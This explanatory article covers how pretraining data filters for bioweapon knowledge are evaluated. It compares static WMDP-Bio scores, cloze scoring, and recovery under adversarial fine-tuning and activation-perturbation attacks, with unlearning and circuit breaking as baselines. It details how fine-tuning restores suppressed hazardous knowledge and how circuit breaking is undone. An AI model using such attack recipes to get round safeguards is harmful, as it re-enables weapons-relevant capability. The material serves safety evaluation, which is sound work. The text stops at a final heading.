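# Testing hazard filters on pretraining data: static benchmarks, adversarial fine-tuning and hazardous text in context

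## How a trained model is used to judge a hazard filter

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a training algorithm runs the model on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and gradually adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model learns whatever helps with prediction, without anyone picking out facts for it to learn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model acquires most of its core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens. Later stages teach it to converse, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford,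 2026) describes these stages as drawing out capabilities that the model already has.

Some of the text on the web could help somebody make a weapon. A hazard filter is a rule or classifier that removes such text from the pretraining data before training starts. Some filters use a list of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled terms typical of papers on dangerous biology, and their simplest filter removed every document that contained two or more of them. Others use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for harmfulness, and remove documents that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but O'Brien and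 colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had evaluated the result.

### Why the classifier's accuracy is not enough

Researchers can evaluate a filter without much compute by testing its classifier on documents whose labels are already known. They measure precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and recall, the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. They often combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which runs from 0 to 1.

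A hazard filter can contain a classifier with a high F1 score and still show no benefit in the model trained on its output. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless examples, and questions from a hazard benchmark to produce harmful ones. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used the small one to scan it, and in one variant added the large one as a second step. The model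 they pretrained on the output of this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The difference may be noise, but even then the filter had no visible benefit, although it included the top-ranked classifier. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used to rank the classifiers.

A pipeline can also work well when its classifier scores poorly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports 44% precision and 98% recall for the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues, for an F1 of about 0.61. More than half of what the classifier flags is harmless, yet a pipeline containing it produced a model that did little better than guessing on hazardous biology. The two F1 scores come from different test documents, so they can't be used to rank the classifiers. The classifier's score is also a poor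 description of the whole pipeline, because the word list did much of the removing. The strictest filter in the study did not use the classifier at all.

Counting the documents a filter catches does not show what a model will learn from the rest. Finding out requires training the model, because its knowledge of a subject does not depend simply on the number of documents about it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, could produce basic French even though it was trained on English documents with only occasional French phrases. A model might likewise learn about a hazard from a few sentences in documents that a filter rightly classes as harmless. Models can also infer things that no single document states, and Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can arise from benign text that a filter has approved. Labelling errors, on the other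 hand, may matter less than feared. Rathi and Radford report that even a weak classifier can filter well if the developer lowers its threshold and uses enough compute for pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) conclude that data selection, however refined, remains a proxy for what the final model will learn.

### Two models that differ only in their data

The standard experiment compares two models with the same architecture, training recipe and quantity of training text. Researchers pretrain one on filtered data and the other on data that still contains the hazardous documents, then give both the same tests. A low score from the filtered model would mean little without this comparison, since a small model may fail virology questions simply because it is small.

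O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each, keeping the architecture and training settings identical. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that this is why the study can make causal claims about the filter. Chen and colleagues matched their pairs by number of examples.

Filtering removes text, so researchers have to make up the difference to train both models on the same amount. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so that enough documents survived the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on part of the remaining data a second time. In one version they also replaced removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep up the share of scientific writing. This matters because the two models differ both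 in what the filter removed and in what replaced it. If cookery had replaced virology, the filtered model might have done worse at all of biology, for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Researchers therefore test neighbouring harmless subjects as well. If the filter is good, the filtered model scores lower on the removed subject and about the same on the others.

Developers don't want to train a very large model twice, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad data filter only at the end of a long training run and may then have to start again. Researchers therefore judge a filter on a proxy model, usually a small one, before the large run begins. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are proxies, as are Glarou and Jaggi's models, the largest of which has about one billion parameters.

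Another kind of substitute is a stand-in subject, which replaces the hazard without changing the size of the model. Rathi and Radford, whose models run from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capability, so they removed medicine and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to it. Below 1.8 billion parameters, their unfiltered models were too weak at multiple-choice questions for a comparison to show anything, so they measured how well each model predicted medical text instead. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology, is a stand-in closer to the hazard. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions on knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of what an attacker would need, and left out the sensitive material itself.

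Each substitution needs to be justified separately. A result for medicine in a one-billion-parameter model might not carry over to a model a hundred times larger, which may learn more from the fragments that a filter misses. It might also not carry over to pathogens, even at the same model size. Specialist laboratory technique is presumably less widespread on the ordinary web than medical text, which may make pathogen text easier or harder to filter.

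### Absence and non-elicitation

Two colleagues are asked for the code to an office door, and neither can give it. One joined yesterday, and nobody has told her the code. The other used it every day last year and can't recall it, but he can still enter it when he is at the keypad. Asking for the code doesn't reveal this difference.

A wrong answer from a model has the same two explanations. Absence means that training never stored the knowledge in the weights, so someone must teach it to the model or supply it. Non-elicitation means that the knowledge is in the weights but dormant, because the test fails to bring it out. Ordinary safety training can leave knowledge dormant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that this training often suppresses capabilities without removing them.

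Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It is 1948.) Now imagine a world in which the right answer is 1949, and the web has 1949 wherever ours has 1948. If a model from that world would have weights that do not differ predictably from those of a model from ours, then the weights carry no information about the answer. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for a procedure that is supposed to delete the fact. The deletion has succeeded if and only if

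I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other. Deeb and Roger had deletion after training in mind, but the condition fits a filtered model just as well, with θ alone in place of U(θ). A perfect filter meets it without effort, since the text that reaches the model is the same in both worlds.

Real filters are imperfect, so absence has to be judged one fact at a time. A single page that slips through may be enough to leave a trace of one date while a thousand others are missing. Deeb and Roger state that the definition covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess. It excludes questions that a good biologist could reason out from a textbook, and filtering out specialist papers will not make a model fail those. Nobody can compute this quantity for a working model, so experimenters have to infer it from how the model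 responds to attempts to extract the fact.

### Three users and the tests that represent them

How hard a test should try to extract hazardous knowledge depends on who will use the model. Someone who only sends prompts, through a website or a paid interface, has the least power over it. The developer keeps the weights, can screen inputs and outputs, and can withdraw the model if trouble appears. The matching test asks a fixed set of questions, with the weights unchanged and no relevant text supplied, and gives a static score. O'Brien and colleagues also ran harder versions, in which they put 16 worked questions and answers before the real question or used adversarial prompts, which an algorithm tunes to extract answers. These versions still test only what a user can get by prompting. In their list of tests for different threats, Deeb and Roger say that direct prompting measures how often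 the information comes out unintentionally.

Someone who has downloaded the weights is in a much stronger position, because they can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller body of text, and it changes the weights. Adversarial fine-tuning uses text on the removed subject to give the model the capability that the filter withheld. Benign fine-tuning uses unrelated text, as a company does when it adapts a model to its own documents, and it also represents an attacker who has no hazardous text. To test a filter against this user, evaluators fine-tune the filtered model and measure how far it moves towards its unfiltered twin, which is called recovery. Casper and colleagues write that a determined user with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the job onerous. A pass-or-fail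 verdict therefore makes little sense, and the useful measure is how many tokens, how much computation or how much money recovery takes.

The remaining user has a model that can search for documents. The search results go into the model's context, the text it reads when it answers, which also includes the user's question and the conversation so far. The model's weights don't change. To represent this user, testers ask the model the same questions twice, once closed-book and once open-book, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. EleutherAI compares the open-book version to a search tool that always finds the right page and nothing misleading, so it gives the model more help than real search does.

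One person can fill more than one of these roles. A user who can only prompt the model can still paste in a paper, and some developers sell fine-tuning without releasing the weights. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model and then connect it to a search engine, a combination that O'Brien and colleagues also tried.

### Methods that start from a model that already knows

Most of the experiments compare filtering with at least one alternative that needs no new pretraining run. One is unlearning, which is training applied after pretraining to suppress knowledge the model has already acquired. Li and colleagues introduced a version called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and keeps its activity on ordinary text close to what it was before. They conceded that RMU may obscure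 knowledge more than it removes it, since they had altered only three of the model's layers.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, which trains the model to redirect the internal activity behind a harmful answer to something unrelated, so that the answer breaks down partway. Circuit breaking and unlearning are useful comparisons for a filter because the experimenters know that the model had the knowledge in its weights before either method was applied. A filtered model and an unlearned one may get the same score on a static benchmark, even though the filtered model never learned the material and the unlearned one did but no longer produces it.

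Chen and colleagues had only static benchmark scores. Their chosen filter reduced the model's margin over guessing on the hazardous questions by about a third. They left for future work the question of what fraction of that reduction fine-tuning or in-context prompting can recover.

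## What static benchmark scores show and miss

Chen and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same six tests. One tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark whose biology part is WMDP-Bio. The other five covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and natural science (ordinary chemistry and biology). Natural science is the closest to the removed subject, and an aggressive filter did most of its damage there. They repeated the comparison at several thresholds to see how much harmless knowledge was lost with each further cut in hazardous knowledge.

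For multiple-choice tests they measured how much of the unfiltered twin's margin over guessing the filtered model kept:

(A_filtered − A_guess) / (A_unfiltered − A_guess)

where A is accuracy. A result of 1 means that the filter changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. At the threshold they selected, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the hazardous questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, and 5.8/8.7 is 0.67, so the filter removed 33% of it. No harmless score fell significantly at this threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy and moved in both directions as the threshold changed.

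### What the 33% amounts to

The same result is a fall of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's raw score. Subtracting the guessing rate before comparing the scores is reasonable, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, which puts k at 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one. These values are rough, because real models also rule out options and half-remember things, but they show that even the unfiltered model knew the answers to only about one question in nine.

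Chen and colleagues report both accuracies with an error of ±0.4 points but do not define it. If it is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the difference between the models has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57 points. The fall of 2.9 points is then about five standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck. The 33% figure is less precise, because an error of 0.4 points is not small relative to margins of 5.8 and 8.7 points. Its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 44%.

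One reason to doubt this reading of the ±0.4 is that WMDP-Bio has too few questions. The sampling error of an accuracy p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), so an error of 0.4 points at these accuracies would require about 14,000 answers. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The stated error may therefore describe something narrower, such as the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If each model's standard error were 1.3 points and the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and a fall of 2.9 could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller than that, because both models answered the same questions, and an unusually hard selection would lower both scores and largely cancel out. How much smaller depends on how often the two models disagreed on individual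 questions, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

### A stronger pair of models, and two filters

O'Brien and colleagues had more room to detect a change because they trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio. They then used their remaining computing budget to train filtered versions. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text also came from the web, and the rest was richer material, including academic papers, Wikipedia and worked instructions.

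Both filters used a list of 6,178 terms. Many are ordinary biology terms, such as "complement activation" and "in situ hybridisation", so the list also catches harmless papers. The strong filter used the list alone in both stages and removed 8.42% of documents from pretraining and 9.36% from annealing. The weak filter was identical during pretraining, but in annealing a classifier reviewed the documents the list had caught, and the filter removed only 4.96% of all annealing documents.

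Neither filter lowered scores much on other benchmarks. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.92%, the weak-filter model 44.82% and the strong-filter model 43.21%. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the weak-filter model beat the unfiltered model by seven points. Removing virology doesn't explain this improvement. Only one model was released for each filter, so it's hard to say how much such scores would change if someone trained the same model again.

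### Answering without reading the question

A multiple-choice score can be high for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%. People who write exam questions tend to make sure the right answer is fully correct, which makes it longer, and write the wrong ones quickly.

To test how well models can guess the answers without the questions, they gave three capable models only the four options. Guessing at random would give 25%. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, scored 54.67%, and the other two scored 51.38% and 50.12%. Llama is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported training data end in December 2023, before the benchmark was released. Their own unfiltered model scored 52.79% with the questions included. Taken at face value, Llama's result shows that a model can reach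 that score from the options alone.

One of their two repairs was to drop the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions.

The other repair, a cloze version, never puts the options side by side. The tester shows the model the question followed by one candidate answer, and records how probable the model finds that answer's text. After doing this for all four candidates, the tester counts the most probable one as the model's choice. A long answer has more tokens, each of which lowers its total probability, so the comparison uses the average per token:

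score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of answer a. Some questions make no sense in this form, for instance those with "both A and D" among the answers. Without them, 1,076 remain. The guessing rate is still 25%.

Dropping the shortcut questions makes the test cleaner, but it also removes questions on which the filter had a large effect. On the 405 dropped questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.33% and the strong-filter model 49.14%, a gap of 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the remaining questions. If models could spot the right option without knowing any biology, a biology filter should have made little difference. Either some of the shortcuts depend on knowing how biologists write, or many of the dropped questions were also easy.

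### One pair of models, two different answers

The scores below are from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's documentation for the released models. The last two rows show unfiltered models that went through circuit breaking after training. O'Brien and colleagues also gave one of them latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and trains it to withstand the disturbance.

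| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Cloze, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |

By Chen and colleagues' calculation, the strong filter removed 42% of the margin over guessing on the multiple-choice version and all of it on the cloze version, while the weak filter removed 50% and 84%. Sampling error is about 1.6 points for the multiple-choice scores and 1.3 for the cloze scores, so on both versions the difference between the two filters is within the noise, but the difference between either filter and no filter is larger than the noise. O'Brien and colleagues also report different scores for the same model in different tables, but these differ by at most 0.7 points, or about six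 questions, which is less than the sampling error.

O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters bring WMDP-Bio scores to near chance. Results on the cloze version support this claim much better than results on the multiple-choice version, where the filtered models still score nine or ten points above chance. Some of that gap may come from hazardous knowledge that got past the filter, and some may come from knowledge of ordinary biology.

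Shortcuts probably account for some of it as well. A question stayed in the set if at least one of the three models failed to guess it. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions from Llama's correct answers leaves 291 out of 868, so Llama could still get 34% of the repaired set right without seeing the questions. The other two models would get 29% and 27%. Llama is ten times the size of the filtered models and may be better at this kind of guessing, but its 34% matches the weak-filter model's score when that model could see the questions.

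The cloze version has the opposite weakness of missing things a model has learned. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained on far more text than the models of O'Brien and colleagues, scored 72.43% on the full benchmark but only 46.28% on the cloze version. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the 868 multiple-choice questions but only matched it on the cloze questions. A model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it, particularly when a wrong answer is phrased more naturally. Chance-level performance on the cloze version therefore does not mean that the model has learned nothing about the subject.

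A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam papers along with the virology, so the model had seen few multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice items screened with the word list. The unfiltered model improved from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed at just under ten percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

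They also tried to draw more knowledge out of the models by prompting. Under few-shot prompting, with 16 worked examples, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one but better than the circuit-broken models. Under adversarial prompts, the filtered models revealed less on average than the circuit-broken ones. Filtering held up best on the cloze questions under both kinds of prompt. This is some evidence against non-elicitation, because better prompts might have brought out dormant knowledge, but it covers only the prompts they tried.

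### Why the lowest score can belong to the model that knows more

On the 868 multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking beats both filters. When latent adversarial training is added, the combination scores eight points below the strong filter, and the two have the same score on the cloze version. A developer who had only these scores would reasonably skip filtering and use circuit breaking.

The circuit-broken models were trained on all the hazardous documents, while the strong-filter model was trained without most of them. The two cloze scores of 24.44% don't show this difference. Fine-tuning soon reveals it by restoring the circuit-broken models' hazardous knowledge.

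The circuit-broken model scores lower despite storing more knowledge, probably because circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever it processes text on the subject, including the question and its options. A filtered model can still read the options, apply general biology and rule out the implausible ones. If so, some of the filtered models' extra points come from intact reasoning rather than hazardous knowledge, and matching the circuit-broken model's score would be the wrong target for a filter. A developer who adjusted the filter's threshold until multiple-choice accuracy fell to 25% might have to remove a lot of harmless biology.

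Static scores can still be evidence of missing knowledge when a filtered model is compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Neither model was trained to hide knowledge, so a lower score for the filtered model most likely means that it learned less of the subject. The lower score cannot show that any particular fact is missing, however, and the inference no longer holds once a developer applies suppression after pretraining.

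### When the unfiltered twin is close to guessing too

A test can show what a filter removed only if the unfiltered model scores above chance. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model beat chance by only 8.7 points, and a smaller model may not beat it at all. Rathi and Radford had this problem with models below 1.8 billion parameters, where multiple-choice questions alone would have given the same result for a perfect filter and a useless one.

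Small models do badly on multiple-choice hazard benchmarks partly because they store fewer rare facts, which make up most of these tests. They may also fail at the format, which requires a model to distinguish four options, match one to the question and produce the right letter. A model can be much better at continuing a sentence about a virus than at answering a multiple-choice question about it.

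Scoring by accuracy also discards information. Suppose that more training raises the probability a model gives to the right answer from 5% to 15%, while a wrong answer stays at 20%. The model has learned something, but it chooses the wrong answer both times. Its score changes only when the right answer overtakes all the others, so a small model can improve for a long time while its accuracy remains at 25%.

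Researchers get round this by measuring loss on held-out text, meaning documents on the subject that were not in the training data. Loss is the quantity that pretraining itself reduces:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model gave each token after reading those before it. A model that predicts the text well has a low loss. In the example above, the rise from 5% to 15% reduces the loss on that answer by log 3, about 1.1, if the answer is a single token. The loss falls even if the correct answer is still not the model's top choice. A single document also provides hundreds or thousands of predictions to score, compared with one mark per exam question. Researchers can therefore use loss to compare small models that are far from able to pass an exam.

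Chen and colleagues used a version of this measure for prose and code, but not for the hazard. They divided the filtered model's perplexity (e^L) by the unfiltered model's and subtracted the result from 2, so 1 again means no change and a lower number means a worse model.

Loss is more sensitive than accuracy but harder to interpret. Most tokens in a medical paper are common words or parts of the stock phrases researchers use to describe their methods and results. A model that has never seen such papers will predict these tokens badly, so its loss will be high even on sentences that contain no medicine. The difference in loss between the two models therefore reflects both factual knowledge and familiarity with the style. Loss also has no natural baseline like the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, so there is no obvious point at which a developer can call the filter good enough. Like accuracy,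 loss is a static measure. Training that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text would presumably raise its loss on that text while leaving the knowledge in the weights, which is the same problem that circuit breaking creates for accuracy.

### What static tests are good for

A developer choosing between two filter thresholds needs to know only which model scores lower on the hazard benchmark without doing worse on other tests, not whether any given fact is absent. Static tests suit this comparison well because they are the same each time, they require no hazardous documents to train on, and anyone with the model can repeat them.

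O'Brien and colleagues also trained and released a model using a much more permissive filter than those in the table. In both pretraining and annealing, a classifier reviewed the documents caught by the word list and removed only those that scored above 0.5, instead of the usual threshold of 0.0105. This removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. According to EleutherAI, the resulting model scored 38.02% on the 868 multiple-choice questions and 29.37% on the cloze questions. The cloze score fell by seven points, compared with twelve for the strong filter, which removed nine times as many pretraining documents. More than half of the measured benefit therefore came from removing the small share of documents that the classifier scored highest. This result would help a developer who worries about losing scientific text to choose a threshold.

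Chen and colleagues got similar help from their static test when it caught out the two-step filter.

A benchmark with more questions can detect smaller differences between filter settings. With about a thousand questions, two independent scores near 30% have to differ by around four points before the difference is clear. Giving every model the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of two models is right on a fifth of 1,273 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.25 points, compared with roughly 1.8 for independent scores. That is enough to tell a permissive threshold from a strict one, but not to choose between neighbouring settings on a scale with many steps. A developer who tries many settings on the same questions will also tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance, and should check it on held-out questions. Static scores don't show whether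 that setting also makes the filtered knowledge hardest to restore by fine-tuning.

Developers often stop at static tests mainly to save compute. That is a good reason when they want to score a hundred saved versions of a model, but a weaker one when they are judging a finished filter. O'Brien and colleagues put the pretraining of one model at about 15,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the processors used for training), or five days on 128 GPUs. Their longest fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which is 34 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining.

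## What happened when filtered models were fine-tuned on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models against a user who has downloaded the weights and has text on the removed subject. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for WMDP, and measured how far the WMDP-Bio scores recovered during training. The benchmark's questions come from the same papers, so the models were trained on the test's source material. Few real attackers would have text so well matched to what they wanted to know.

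The papers had also supplied the filter's word list and many of the labelled examples for its classifier. This shared source makes the attack text ideal for the exam, but it probably also makes the filter unusually well suited to it. A developer without an expert-made collection of papers on a hazard might build a filter that misses more.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned on text that the filter had removed. They used the 80,000 documents from the annealing data that their classifier scored as most hazardous, less than 2% of the roughly 4.4 million documents the weak filter removed at that stage. Over the same 150 million tokens, fine-tuning on these documents raised scores less than fine-tuning on the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed. Until someone tests that, the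 WMDP papers are the harder test, and the main results below use them.

### How the attack worked

Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. Each batch contained 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and the training algorithm updated the weights after every batch. A full run took up to 10,000 of these updates, called steps. This is a lot of fine-tuning, but it amounts to about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens originally used to train each model.

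Two of the four runs on each model changed all of its weights. The other two used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices and only they change during training. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. If B and A are 16 entries wide, they have 131,072 entries between them, or less than 1% as many.

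The published curves show the average of all four runs, with shading for the standard deviation. The average is a fair summary of a typical attack, but an attacker can run several and keep the best model. If full fine-tuning and LoRA performed differently, the average would understate what the better method achieves.

The unfiltered and circuit-broken models went through the same fine-tuning attack. Their results show how much training on the papers raises the scores of models that already have the knowledge in their weights.

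### Where the curves began and ended

On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the weak-filter model started 9.0 points below its unfiltered counterpart and the strong-filter model 7.6 points below. On the cloze questions, the gaps were 9.6 and 11.9 points.

O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that all the models improved, but that the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one at the end. That comparison doesn't show what share of the gap had closed. The filtered models ranked lower on both versions of the test, which matters because each version has its own weaknesses.

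The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning, which meant gaining 13 to 16 points on the multiple-choice questions. They scored lower than the filtered models before fine-tuning but higher afterward. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones.

The same reversal happens with unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with the methods that looked best before fine-tuning regained the most accuracy on the unwanted subject afterwards. RMU had brought Zephyr-7B-β's accuracy on that subject close to chance, and fine-tuning raised it by 28 points. Another method had damaged the same model so badly that its general accuracy was only 26%. Fine-tuning raised that to 55% and accuracy on the unwanted subject by 17 points,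 so part of the apparent recovery of knowledge came from repairing the general damage. Such damage is less likely to explain the recovery in O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models, because their general scores had barely fallen before the attack.

### What "resisted" means

O'Brien and colleagues call a filter tamper-resistant if the filtered model's WMDP-Bio score stays below the unfiltered baseline after tampering. A filtered model can therefore regain much of what it lacked and still count as resistant. They distinguish resistance from robustness, and say they don't expect a filter to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good text about the removed subject. They hope resistance is enough against people who have little such text.

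"Below the baseline" can mean two things, because the unfiltered model also improves when it is fine-tuned. Write F₀ and F₁ for the filtered model's score before and after the attack, and T₀ and T₁ for its twin's. Measured against the untouched twin, recovery is

(F₁ − F₀) / (T₀ − F₀)

and measured against a twin that went through the same attack, it is

1 − (T₁ − F₁) / (T₀ − F₀)

Suppose that fine-tuning raises a filtered model from 34% to 41% and its twin from 43% to 47% (the final scores are invented). The filtered model has recovered seven of the nine points by which it trailed the twin before fine-tuning, or 78%. But if the twin's fine-tuned score is the baseline, the gap has only shrunk from nine points to six, a recovery of 33%.

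The second figure should matter more to a developer deciding whether to filter, since an attacker would fine-tune whichever model the developer released. The first is more relevant to someone who thinks the unfiltered model was already too dangerous and wants to know whether fine-tuning can make the filtered model as capable. A fine-tuned filtered model might be less capable than a fine-tuned unfiltered model but still match the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning.

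Some public descriptions of the result claimed more than either measure supported. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But training the filtered models on the papers did raise their scores. It would be more accurate to say that the models had less to build on, and that 305 million tokens of training did not make up the difference.

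### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

For the benign version, O'Brien and colleagues kept the same settings and replaced the biology papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. WikiText is a very unlikely source for the specialised answers that the circuit-broken models regained, so those answers must have been in the weights already. This is the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking suppressed knowledge without removing it. Circuit breaking probably fails so easily because it changes the model fairly shallowly, and training on the new data does nothing to preserve that change.

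The filtered models' flat scores are what one would expect if the knowledge were absent, but they don't prove it, because benign fine-tuning does not bring back all dormant knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models unlearned by representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. Fine-tuning on the unwanted subject often restored them to nearly their original accuracy, but fine-tuning on WikiText did not. A tester who used only WikiText might have concluded that the knowledge these models had before unlearning was gone. So although a rise in scores after benign fine-tuning is strong evidence of dormant knowledge, the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

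### Disturbing the model's internal activity

O'Brien and colleagues ran another attack, which doesn't change the model's weights but disturbs its internal activity as it reads the prompt. An algorithm adjusted the disturbance at five layers until the model did well on 32 practice questions. They then applied the same disturbance while the model answered the real questions. They repeated the attack three times on each model.

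This was the only attack on which the filtered models did not perform best. It raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better. Latent adversarial training prepares a model for this type of disturbance, so its success here makes sense. On the cloze questions, the attack did not work against the filtered models, and filtering was the better defence.

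O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, because 32 practice questions can't contain the answers to 868 others. The disturbance must have either improved the models' guessing or brought out knowledge already stored in them. If it had brought out much knowledge of biology, the cloze scores should have risen too, because both versions require the same facts.

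The cloze version can miss things a model has learned, which weakens that argument. Someone could test it by giving the disturbed models the answer options without the questions. If their scores rose by as much as before, it probably wouldn't be because the models knew the answers to the questions.

Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack. O'Brien and colleagues say the combination may also help slightly against fine-tuning.

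### Learning biology or learning to take the test

The same doubt applies to the fine-tuning curves. A filtered model that gains five points after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology may have learned the missing facts, or it may have become better at this kind of test.

The extra training on screened multiple-choice items added about two points to both the unfiltered and the weak-filter model, which gives a rough idea of how much the exam format could matter. The filtered model appeared to recover a fifth of what it lacked when compared with the untouched twin, though it had been taught none of the removed subject. Almost all of that recovery disappeared when the twin had the same training, because practice with the format helped both models equally. This is another reason to fine-tune the twin as well.

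Two points may be too high an estimate for the adversarial runs, since research papers contain few multiple-choice questions. But papers could help a model guess in other ways, such as by showing it how biologists phrase careful, correct statements.

A failed experiment offers some support for this. To test whether false information would protect a filtered model better than no information, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the WMDP papers. One contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. They mixed these papers into the annealing data of models with the strong filter. Under later fine-tuning, the models improved slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but the false papers gave no other extra protection and often raised WMDP-Bio scores.

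Wrong facts shouldn't teach a model the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the corrupted papers raised scores by making the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, real papers could do the same, and some of the recovery after adversarial fine-tuning may have the same cause. Alternatively, Claude may have left many true statements in the papers it rewrote, and the models could have learned real biology from them.

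### How the attack compares with earlier ones

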